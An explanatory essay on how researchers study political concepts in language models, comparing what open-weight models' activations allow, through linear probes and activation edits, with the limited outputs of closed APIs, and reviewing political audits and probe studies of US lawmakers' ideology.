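# Open-weight language models in the study of political concepts: what access to weights and activations makes possible

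## Open weights, activations and the levels of access to a model

A large language model continues a text one piece at a time by computing with billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer set during training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the model. Others keep them on their own servers and sell the model's replies over the internet. Researchers use both kinds of model to study how language models handle ideology, political parties and subjects that a government does not want discussed. How much they can learn depends a good deal on whether they have the weights.

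In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked Mistral-7b-instruct, a small model that anyone can download, for an essay on immigration in the United States. Besides the essay, they had the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each word. They used the activations of a single component to colour the essay word by word, from blue for liberal to red for conservative. They could also have saved the probability of every word the model could have written instead, or changed some activations partway through and compared the two essays.

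The same request can be sent to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI runs on its own machines. Programs reach it through an API, an interface that takes in text and sends back a reply. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for that interface, lists what can come back: the text or a refusal and, on request, the log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote and to the leading alternatives. No field holds activations. Log-probabilities are also unavailable for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires programmers to remove the log-probability settings unless they switch off the model's hidden reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to do so. The reasoning may run to tens of thousands of tokens (words and word fragments), which OpenAI counts and bills for but does not show. The researcher therefore receives only the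 essay and a token count.

Other hosted models give slightly more access. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, does accept the "no reasoning" setting. Google, like OpenAI, may be restricting access in its newer models, but the evidence is one user's post on its developer forum. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that the user could get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

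### How a transformer gets from a sentence to the next word

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar processing steps called layers. Suppose the immigration essay has got as far as "those who support immigration argue that it can". The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words (in Mistral's essay "perspectives" is two tokens, "pers" and "pectives"). It then looks up a starting vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The model keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it.

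Llama-2-7b-chat, another of the models that Kim and colleagues studied, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each. An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. At the token "can", a head might bring forward something from "support" and "immigration", so that later layers have to hand what the sentence is about and whose view it reports. After the heads, a small network called an MLP works on each token separately and adds its own contribution. If r is the residual stream, x the activation of one head, and the small letters l and h number the layer and the head, then each layer computes

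xₗₕ = ATTNₗₕ(Pₗₕ rₗ₋₁)

aₗ = Qₗ₁xₗ₁ + Qₗ₂xₗ₂ + … + Qₗ₃₂xₗ₃₂

rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + aₗ + MLPₗ(rₗ₋₁ + aₗ)

Here P is a matrix that shrinks the residual stream to the size of one head, and Q is a matrix that expands the head's result back to the original size. Like Kim and colleagues' version, this one leaves out some rescaling steps. After the last layer, the model scores each token v in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of r₃₂ and a fixed vector uᵥ. The probability that v comes next is proportional to exp(uᵥ · r₃₂).

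To illustrate the last step, suppose the vocabulary had only three words, with a score of 5 for "bring", 4 for "help" and 2 for "harm". The exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6 and 7.4, and dividing each by their sum gives 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. The program draws one word at random in those proportions, or in some set-ups takes the most probable one, then adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next word. With random draws, "harm" would appear about once in 28 tries, so someone who sees only the finished text would need many runs to estimate its probability, while someone who sees the probabilities gets the 3.5% from a single run.

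The equations also distinguish weights from activations. The matrices P and Q, the vectors u and the numbers inside the MLP are weights, which stay the same whether the essay is about immigration or abortion. The vectors x and r are activations, which the model computes afresh for each text. The weights alone therefore reveal very little about politics, and a researcher has to run political text through the model and examine the activations it produces. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) alters the weights and so affects every later reply, whereas a change to an activation lasts for one run.

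Getting at the activations takes little programming. With the widely used *transformers* software library, these lines copy the activations of all 32 heads in the fifteenth layer of a Llama model, then add a vector to them before the computation goes on:

```python
saved = []

def hook(module, inputs):
    x = inputs[0]            # activations of the 32 heads, for every token
    saved.append(x.clone())  # keep a copy
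    return (x + shift,)      # hand back a changed version

model.model.layers[14].self_attn.o_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(hook)
```

Layers are counted from zero, so 14 is the fifteenth layer, and `o_proj` is the library's name for the Q matrices. If `shift` is all zeros, the model runs as usual and the code only records the activations. Across the whole model, a 300-token essay yields 300 × 1,024 head activations, or 307,200 vectors. Researchers look for political concepts in these vectors with probes, which are simple statistical models that predict a label from activations.

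### Base models and instruct models

Developers train a model in at least two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Asked for an essay on immigration, it may well produce a list of further essay questions, because such lists are common on the web. Further training on instructions, preferred answers and refusals then produces an instruct model, the kind used in chat products. Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b-instruct are both instruct models.

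*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) recommends giving outside evaluators the base model too, because it has no safety training to hide what the model can do. Political researchers can also compare it with the instruct model. If the instruct model writes evenly balanced essays on immigration, the balance may come from the pre-training text or from later training, and only this comparison can separate the two explanations. Many downloadable models are available in both versions, while hosted products usually offer only the finished one.

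### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call a model open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Their test is whether a user can get the full probability distribution over next tokens. They do not require the developer to release the training data. They define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. That procedure may include filters and extra instructions as well as the model, so the reply may not come from the model alone.

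Newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these models are only open-weight, because their developers withhold training code and data and sometimes attach restrictive licences. The report's scale of access has seven levels. The first four, starting with the most closed, are models that no outsider can use, models inside an app, models behind an API, and models that customers can fine-tune through an API. The three open levels are downloadable weights, weights with data and code under some restrictions on use, and all of these without restrictions.

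Open-weight models in late 2026 include Meta's Muse Spark and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, lists GLM-5.3 under the company's own licence. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* adds Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab and Laguna S 2.1 from Poolside, both from July. Fully open models are rarer. In September the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with their weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The largest has 375 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash are closed.

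CNA contrasts IFM with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it describes as not releasing their models for download, but Bengio and colleagues record that OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The terms "open" and "closed" therefore suit individual models better than companies.

Open weights are enough for most experiments in this field, because researchers need nothing more to record and change activations. But weights alone are not enough to find out where a political concept came from. A researcher may find that a Llama model separates Democrats from Republicans internally, but be unable to trace this to particular training documents because Meta has not published them. Michaelov and colleagues note more generally that answering questions about the effect of training data requires the data, and often the checkpoints and gradients too.

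Small, fully open models now make such work affordable. *Introducing Olmicro*, from Ai2, the American research institute that also makes the Olmo models, announced five base models on November 30, 2026, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, together with 1,707 checkpoints. Researchers could use the checkpoints to find when in training a model starts to represent the parties differently. Only a fifth of Olmicro's layers are full-attention layers and the rest are recurrent, so older techniques that read attention heads apply directly to only a small part of the model.

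Some models are also hard to run even though anyone can download them. Muse Spark has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks* mentions that two high-end Apple desktop computers are enough to run it. Kim and colleagues worked with models of about 7 billion parameters, a size typical of academic budgets. Model size affects how far such findings generalize, which is discussed later.

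### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

People who evaluate AI systems classify access by what it exposes, using names borrowed from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access covers all internal states and the ability to change them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the definitions that much later work repeats. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds detail to these definitions and uses them to propose a set of access levels for evaluators. The table below mostly follows Charnock and colleagues. Gradients, in its fifth row, are the rates at which a chosen output would change if each weight or activation were changed slightly.

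| What the researcher gets | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | On the researcher's own data | Also with a training objective of the researcher's choice |
| Activations | No | Some, to read | All, to read and change |
| Gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Weights | No | No | Yes, though not always a copy to keep |

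Authors disagree about what belongs in the middle column, grey-box access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box, while *Expanding External Access* counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a fourth category, "outside-the-box", along with training data and company documents. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a business that has built a product on someone else's model and has the logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but no access to the model's internals.

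Activations are hard to assign to one level of access, even within a single paper. Casper and colleagues say that grey-box access can include "inner neuron activations", but their table of techniques marks interpretability work on weights and activations as impossible with grey-box access. This is probably because the table uses output probabilities as the standard case of grey-box access.

The label is therefore a poor guide to what a researcher did. Under the table above, a researcher who studies GPT-6 Luna with log-probabilities has grey-box access and one who studies GPT-6.2 Astra has black-box access, although both are ordinary customers of the same API and neither can see any activations. For any political study, it is safer to check which rows of the table the researchers had access to.

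Researchers also do not need to possess a model's weights to access its activations. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and the outsiders' code runs there. Remote research services already work roughly this way for open-weight models. For closed models, developers' unwillingness is a bigger obstacle than the technology. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model whose internal states outside researchers could access.

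### Four kinds of political concept

The word "political" is too loose to specify what a researcher hopes to find in a vector. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "political perspective" can mean several things, and they choose one, the position of US lawmakers on the liberal–conservative axis. They measure this with DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists compute from recorded votes in Congress, running from -1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. This score measures **ideology**. Research on language models also deals with **party**, meaning membership of or attachment to an organisation such as the Democrats; **stance**, a position for or against something specific, such as more immigration; and **censored subjects**, topics that a state or a developer does not want a model to discuss freely, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

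In the present US Congress, party and ideology go together so closely that evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. They are still distinct, since Joe Manchin, during his years as a Democratic senator, shared a party with Elizabeth Warren but stood far from her in ideology. Suppose that two parties are equal in size and every member of the first scores to the left of every member of the second. A variable that records only party then has a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the ideology score, where 1 would mean identical orderings. So a researcher who finds a pattern of activations that correlates at 0.87 with DW-NOMINATE scores may have found a fine-grained scale of ideology, or may have found only the difference between Democrats and Republicans. To tell which, the researcher has to check whether the pattern also tracks the scores within each party.

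People with different ideologies can share a stance, as when a libertarian and a socialist both want more immigration. It also matters whose stance the activations reflect. The essay by Mistral-7b-instruct first gives the case of those who support immigration and then the case of those who oppose it, and the model has to keep track of both to write either. Activations that reflect opposition to immigration at some word in the second half show that the model is representing that view at that point, but they are no evidence that it would favour the view if asked for a recommendation.

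To study censorship, researchers need to find out whether a model has the information and whether something stops it from giving that information. A refusal to discuss the facts about Tiananmen Square can look much like a vague answer from a model whose training data lacked them. A method for finding a liberal–conservative axis would not help to tell these two explanations apart, and a censored subject need not involve left and right.

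## What a closed model's outputs can and cannot show about its political concepts

A model's replies can be as ambiguous about ideology and party as a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square is about what the model knows. Suppose a closed model answers questions on taxes, guns and abortion much as a typical Democrat would. It may place every issue on one internal liberal–conservative scale, or it may have picked up a separate habit for each issue. A researcher with an ordinary API account would like to find out which, and there is a short argument that they cannot:

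1. A claim about how a model represents a political concept is a claim about its internal states.
2. A model's outputs do not determine its internal states.
3. The API of a closed model returns only outputs.
4. So nobody can test such a claim about a closed model through its API.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise faces a decent objection, and the conclusion is somewhat narrower than it looks here.

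### Whether a leaning is anything more than behaviour

People who call a chatbot left-wing often mean only that its answers tend to fall on the left. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, give a good reason to claim no more than that. They had seven open-weight models play 200,000 invented characters and answer the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Without any political label, the character descriptions spread the answers of the 7–8 billion parameter models over 14–35% of the compass, and those of the largest models over as much as 49%. Adding a right-authoritarian label moved every model in the expected direction, but a left-libertarian label moved three of the four small models to the right on economics.

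Results like these make it hard to name one position that a model "really" holds. Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that such scores describe behaviour that depends on the interaction, rather than directly measuring a fixed property of the model. If a political leaning is only behaviour of this kind, premise 1 is irrelevant, because researchers can observe behaviour through an API.

A closed model's outputs seem sufficient for studying its political leanings. For example, a researcher can test whether GPT-6 Astra answers to the left of Gemini 3.6 Flash by giving both models the same questions. But questionnaire scores cannot show whether a model stores party and ideology along the same direction, because that depends on its internal representations. Studies of open-weight models can also be limited to answers. Bernardelle and colleagues could have recorded the activations of all seven models,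 but they studied the models' answers.

Someone could extend the objection by defining "represents party" behaviourally, so that a model represents party if its replies vary with party in sensible ways. Premise 1 would then be false by definition. But two models with identical replies would also represent party identically, even if changing the same vector in both altered only one model's essays. Researchers who edit activations want to study that difference, and under this definition they would just need another word for it.

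### Two models with the same outputs

An example with two-number vectors proves premise 2. A transformer scores each word by the dot product of a final vector and that word's fixed weights. If the final vector is (2, 1) and the word's weights are (3, 4), the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Another model with the vector (4, 1) and the weights (1.5, 4) produces the same score, since 4 × 1.5 + 1 × 4 = 10.

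The two models agree on every text because one is a copy of the other, with the first coordinate doubled and the weight that multiplies it halved. For example, if another text produces the vector (1, −2) in the original model, it produces (2, −2) in the copy, and both models give a score of −5.

Their internal geometry still differs. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, −2) are at right angles in the original, but the corresponding vectors in the copy, (4, 1) and (2, −2), are about 59 degrees apart. If these vectors were the directions for economic and social conservatism, "the model keeps economic and social conservatism separate" would describe the original well but the copy poorly. No conversation with either model could reveal this difference.

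The same trick works in real models. In a Llama model, the matrix Q maps an attention head's activations directly back to the residual stream. Anyone with the weights could double those that produce a given coordinate of the activations and halve the column of Q that multiplies it. The model would write the same text as before, but a probe on these activations, where Kim and colleagues looked for ideology, would find a different direction.

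A model's outputs do not determine which direction in its activations represents a concept, and they may not even show whether the concept is represented at all. Suppose the model scores each possible next word from the vector (2, 1, p), where p is 1 when the speaker in the text is a Democrat and −1 when the speaker is a Republican. A word with weights (3, 4, 0) scores 6 + 4 + 0 = 10 whatever p is. If every word in the vocabulary has a zero weight on p, the model's replies never depend on p, even though it encodes party perfectly and a linear probe on the activations would easily find it.

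Training is unlikely to create an internal number that has no effect. More realistically, pre-training could create a signal because it helps to predict partisan text, and later training could then cut that signal's influence on replies to almost nothing. From its outputs alone, that model would look the same as one that had never learned about parties.

### What log-probabilities add

Log-probabilities are more informative than a finished sentence, but the model computes them from the final vector. For two words v and w, in the notation used earlier,

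log p(v) − log p(w) = (uᵥ − u_w) · r₃₂

A researcher who knew the weights u and the log-probability of every word could usually solve these equations for r₃₂, the residual stream after the last layer. A customer of a closed model does not know u, so the doubling trick still applies. The customer also sees only a few of the log-probabilities. Five log-probabilities give only five equations for the 4,096 unknown entries of r₃₂ in Llama-2-7b.

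Even if we knew r₃₂ exactly, we could infer little about how the model arrived at it. The residual stream is a running sum, and different terms can give the same total, as 7 + 3 and 12 − 2 both give 10. One layer could add a party signal that the next few layers use and a later layer subtracts. Log-probabilities therefore constrain the residual stream at the last layer but barely constrain it at earlier layers.

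### What behaviour can still rule out

A defender of API research can accept all this and reply that scientists seldom prove their hypotheses anyway. They compare hypotheses by how well each predicts the data, which can include a model's behaviour.

The reply is fairly strong. If changing only "Democrat" to "Republican" in a prompt about a senator reliably changes the model's outputs, the model must encode something that distinguishes the two prompts, because the difference has to pass through the activations to reach the text. Outputs can therefore show that a model has and uses a piece of information, but because of cases like p, they cannot show that it lacks the information.

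Behaviour can also provide evidence about how a model's political views are connected. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) put 200 yes/no questions to a range of models. In one experiment, each question followed four others, on topics such as vaccine mandates and immigration, that had already been answered from the left or from the right. The larger and newer models shifted their own answers to match, mostly on economic questions. We would expect this shift from a model with a general left–right scale, rather than one with an unconnected habit for each issue. If the shift had a probability of 80% under the scale hypothesis and 20% under the separate-habits hypothesis, observing it would multiply the odds in favour of a scale by four.

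The same calculation shows that behaviour cannot distinguish the model with (2, 1) from its copy with (4, 1). Each possible reply has the same probability under both, so each observation multiplies the odds between them by exactly 1, and asking more questions cannot change those odds. Evidence to separate them has to come from inside the model or from what researchers already know about similar models.

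A model's outputs can also favour a more mundane explanation than the one a researcher is testing. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote their questions so that "Yes" became the less liberal answer. If the models' answers had depended only on the politics of the examples, they should have reversed. Most models' answers instead shifted in unexpected ways, so Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had included similar questionnaires.

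Outputs from a closed model's API can show that the model makes some political distinction, and they can support one broad account of how it does so, but they cannot show that the model lacks a distinction or how it represents one internally.

### Two audits from 2026

Most political research on closed models consists of audits, in which researchers send many questions to a model and score the replies. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French. They sent each of the 62 statements in a separate call, so that no answer could influence the next, and ran the full set four times for each model and language, making 3,720 calls in the main experiment.

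Five models form ten pairs, and each pair can be compared by which model is further to the left. When the language changed from English to Spanish or French, between four and five of the ten comparisons reversed, depending on the language and the axis. If the French ranking were unrelated to the English one, about five would reverse by chance. The estimate is rough because there are only five models, and some of the reversals involved models with nearly equal scores. Still, an English ranking of these models on this test is close to useless for predicting the French one.

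How much language matters depends on the test. Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the exercise with fresh translations, with paraphrases and with a different questionnaire. Differences between languages remained each time, but particular shifts changed in size and sometimes in direction. They also cite Weeber and colleagues, who found almost no differences when they gave six models 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five European languages.

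Levy Yeyati and colleagues observed neither the models' internal representations nor their training data, so they do not attribute the differences to any mechanism. The replies are consistent with several explanations. GPT-5.2 might have a separate French leaning, learned from French text. It might instead have a single internal position that is expressed differently in French, or its post-training might have covered English more thoroughly.

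*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of questions within English. The preregistered study tested seven open-weight and three closed models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One experiment asked the same policy question in two vocabularies, for example with "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Another put a politically loaded assumption into the question. On a five-point scale of stance, the choice of vocabulary moved the average answer by 0.74 points and the assumption moved it by 1.14, in each case towards the side that the wording suggested. All ten models showed both effects, in multiple choice and in free text, and 38 of the 40 resulting comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction for the similarity of questions on the same topic.

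The effect of the assumptions is harder to interpret than the effect of the vocabulary, because a model that agrees with a true statement about immigrants' taxes has not necessarily changed its position on immigration policy. Changing the vocabulary reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones.

The gap has at least three possible explanations. The closed models might have a less partisan understanding of the vocabulary, which would mean a small p in the example above. They might instead represent the politics of "illegal immigrants" just as strongly but give it little weight in the answer. The provider's hidden instructions might also account for some of the gap. With the seven open-weight models, a researcher could check how strongly the politics is represented by probing the activations at the words in question. For the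 three closed models, the only evidence is the 4.2% figure, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

Audits of refusals by Chinese models have the same limit. Forced-choice and open-ended results for the same Llama model show that the format of a question can matter as much as its wording. Later sections discuss both the audits and the Llama results.

### What the main providers return in December 2026

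The objection to premise 3 is that some APIs return more than text. This objection was stronger a few years ago. Michaelov and colleagues report that Jurassic-1 and the original GPT-3 gave researchers either the full distribution over next words or the probability of any word they chose. They know of no closed model that has done so since.

OpenAI supplies log-probabilities only when the model's reasoning is switched off. GPT-6 Luna allows this, but Astra does not. OpenAI also lists GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Sol as allowing it, and GPT-6.1 Sol as not allowing it. Customers can likewise set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, only with reasoning off. On request, OpenAI returns the reasoning in encrypted form for the customer to send back in the next turn.

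Anthropic offers less. Its *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its page on calling Claude with OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave out temperature and similar settings, and states that reasoning is always on. The API also rejects any request that supplies the opening words of Claude's reply. Political researchers used to find this technique useful because a reply that already begins "Between agree and disagree, I choose" is hard to finish evasively. Customers can ask to see Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic says they get a summary, never the raw text.

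Google has reduced access to Gemini's log-probabilities. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for the chosen word and its leading alternatives and declared that Gemini's reasoning was "no longer a black box". A user who had been collecting five alternatives per word from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro later got an error from the same request and asked on Google's forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* When J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the answer on the forum was that it is working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

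The objection therefore holds for a few of OpenAI's models, but even there it makes little difference. Log-probabilities count as outputs for the purposes of premise 2, and so does reasoning text, which the model writes word by word like any other text. None of these providers returns activations.

The loss of log-probabilities also makes plain behavioural work less precise. Bianchi and colleagues wanted the probability that each model would answer "Yes". For models that return this probability, they needed one run per question. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano do not return it, so the researchers asked each question ten times and counted the "Yes" answers. Ten runs can only give an estimate in steps of 10 percentage points, with a standard error of up to 16 points. Averaging over 100 questions brings the standard error below 2 points, so the averages are more reliable than the estimates for single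 questions.

Bianchi and colleagues also set the temperature to its maximum for the repeated runs, which pulls the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" closer together. OpenAI's maximum has long been 2, which would turn a 90% chance of "Yes" into 75%. The estimates for the two GPT-5 models may therefore look less certain than those for models whose probabilities came directly from the API.

### Why even claims about behaviour are shaky

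Michaelov and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that closed models are less adequate, even for questions about behaviour, than the argument so far suggests.

Research on closed models faces what has been called the versioning problem: a finding about a model is useful only if the next person to use that name gets the same model. Between March and June 2023, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of whether numbers are prime changed by up to 60%, though their names stayed the same. Providers also launch new models and withdraw old ones. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record four launches between September 22 and November 9, not counting a restricted version of one of them. They also give a retirement date of November 30 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, fourteen months after the date in its full name. OpenAI marked several GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 names for shutdown in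 July and August. Anyone who wants to repeat the language audit on GPT-5.2 would first need to find out whether the same version is still available.

Researchers can reduce this problem by requesting a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and reporting it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues recorded the exact model identifier returned with every call. This identifies which version they measured, but it does not keep that version available. Michaelov and colleagues would also want the provider to guarantee long-term access to old versions, but they knew of none that did.

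A closed system's reply can be hard to attribute to the model alone, because filters, hidden instructions, web search and the rule for picking words can all affect it. Claude Fable 5.2 has safety classifiers that can decline requests, and customers can choose to have declined requests sent automatically to an older model, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Political questions probably trigger this rarely, but an audit with the option switched on could mix answers from two models. Anthropic also announced in November that text from some Claude models carries a watermark. Text watermarks generally favour certain words among those that are about equally likely, so a count of loaded words in a Claude essay on immigration may partly reflect the watermark.

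Information restriction is another limit, because many tests need the probability of a particular word that the model may never write. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something. A good test of physical sense is whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its top choice is a third word. A political version would compare the probabilities of "illegal" and "undocumented" before "immigrants" in otherwise identical sentences. Asking the model which word is more likely cannot replace this measurement, because its answer may not match the probabilities it computes.

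Michaelov and colleagues put these problems together in a table of research goals, given here in slightly plainer words.

| Research goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure a model's behaviour | Only in principle, if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
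| Explain behaviour by means of more behaviour | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour by means of internal states | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The last row is consistent with the argument from premises. The middle rows seem a little strict for political work. An opinion poll also describes only one moment, and people still find it useful if it is dated. Michaelov and colleagues make a similar concession, writing that if versioning were solved, researchers could evaluate and compare closed systems as complete commercial products, as long as they did not claim to know why one differs from another.

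They also accept closed models for some purposes. A strong result from a closed model can serve as an upper benchmark for open models, though an unstable one. Researchers who study how AI affects people, including how it harms them, should generally use the systems people actually use. In studies of harm, a single clear case may be enough to matter. Much political auditing is research of this kind. The right way to test whether voters with different vocabularies get different answers about immigration is to test the product with all its filters and hidden instructions, and a reversal rate of 4.2% in closed models is enough to show that this happens.

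## Reading a political concept from a model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's activations usually look for party or ideology in them with a linear probe, which makes predictions from a weighted sum of the activations. Probes have achieved some impressive results in political research, but they could do nearly as well on a model that represented only each politician's party.

### How a linear probe works

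Building a probe takes four steps, and the study of US lawmakers by Kim and colleagues is a good example of each.

1. **Label some texts.** They wrote one prompt for each of the 552 people with a DW-NOMINATE score for the 116th Congress (2019–2021), including the president. The prompt asks for a statement by the named politician and starts the reply with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". The label is the politician's score.
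2. **Record the activations.** They ran each prompt through the model and saved the activation of every attention head at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Llama-2-7b-chat this gives 1,024 vectors per politician, each with 128 numbers.
3. **Fit the weights.** For each head separately, they used half of the politicians to find the weights that best predict the score.
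4. **Test on the rest.** They predicted the scores of the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the two results.

If x₁ to x₁₂₈ are the numbers in one head's activation, the predicted score is

ŷ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₁₂₈x₁₂₈

Ridge regression chooses the weights θ that make this total as small as possible over the training half:

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ₁₂₈²)

The first part penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. Without the second part, 128 weights fitted to 276 politicians would partly fit chance patterns in the sample. The exact strength of the penalty, λ, matters little. For Llama-2's best head, the test result was 0.818 with no penalty, 0.854 with λ = 1 and 0.843 with λ = 1,000.

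For a label with two values, such as party, researchers usually prefer logistic regression. It turns a weighted sum of the entries of the activation h into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), and fits w and b so that the probabilities match the labels. In both methods, the fitted weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe's score measures how far an activation lies along it.

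Many researchers believe that models store important concepts as directions of this kind. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and people often state it too vaguely to test. Kim and colleagues adopt a testable version, under which a linear probe predicts the concept accurately from the activations and a more flexible, non-linear probe does no better. If a model had stored ideology as a position around a circle, the non-linear probe should predict it more accurately.

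### Predicting lawmakers' scores in three small models

Kim and colleagues measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and true orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Many heads in the middle layers, roughly the 10th to the 20th, reached about 0.8.

| Rank correlation | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
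| Best head, linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best head, non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Best head, shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Same 32 heads, 400 news outlets | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

The non-linear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, clearly outperformed the linear probes only in Vicuna and did worse in Mistral. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but the neural networks have more weights to fit, so a sample larger than 276 training examples might have favoured them.

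For the third row, Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the lawmakers at random. The resulting 0.15 is about what picking the best of many heads should produce by chance. With 276 lawmakers in each half, a single head's averaged correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the largest of 1,024 such correlations would typically be about 0.14. This selection effect is much smaller than 0.85.

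The information is also spread across many heads. Averaging the predictions of the 512 best heads in Llama-2, half of its total, still gives 0.848. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2b, a smaller model from Google.

### How far party alone would get

In the earlier example, two parties of equal size do not overlap in ideology. If each lawmaker has a rank between 0 for the most liberal and 1 for the most conservative, the Democrats' average rank is 0.25 and the Republicans' is 0.75. Each party's average is 0.25 from the overall mean, so the variance between the parties is 0.25², or 1/16. Evenly spread ranks have a total variance of 1/12, so party accounts for three quarters of the variance in rank.

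Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. If a probe separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each party at random, the two sets of ranks share only the difference between parties, and the correlation is 0.75. If the probe instead gives every member of a party the same score, its scores contain no random variation within parties, and the correlation is the square root of 0.75, the 0.87 given earlier.

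A probe on real activations practically never gives two people the same score, so 0.75 is the fairer benchmark, and Kim and colleagues' results are above it. We can even estimate by how much the probes must order lawmakers correctly within parties. If that within-party correlation is r, the total is

ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

Llama-2's best head would need an r of about 0.42 to reach its total of 0.854, and Vicuna's 32-head average would need 0.54 to reach 0.885. If a probe puts some lawmakers in the wrong party, r has to be even higher to produce the same total.

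So the probes probably pick up something more than party, but this is an inference from the overall correlation. Kim and colleagues do not report a correlation within either party, in the paper or its appendix. Their data and code are public, so anyone who can run the models could calculate these correlations.

Even a within-party correlation of 0.5 could arise without any scale of ideology, if the activations reflect how strongly the model associates a politician with a party. Text about Joe Manchin often mentions agreement with Republicans, so the model might associate him only weakly with the Democrats, and a probe would then place him near the centre. One way to separate the two explanations would be to test whether the probe still correctly orders the liberal half of the Democrats, whose party is in little doubt.

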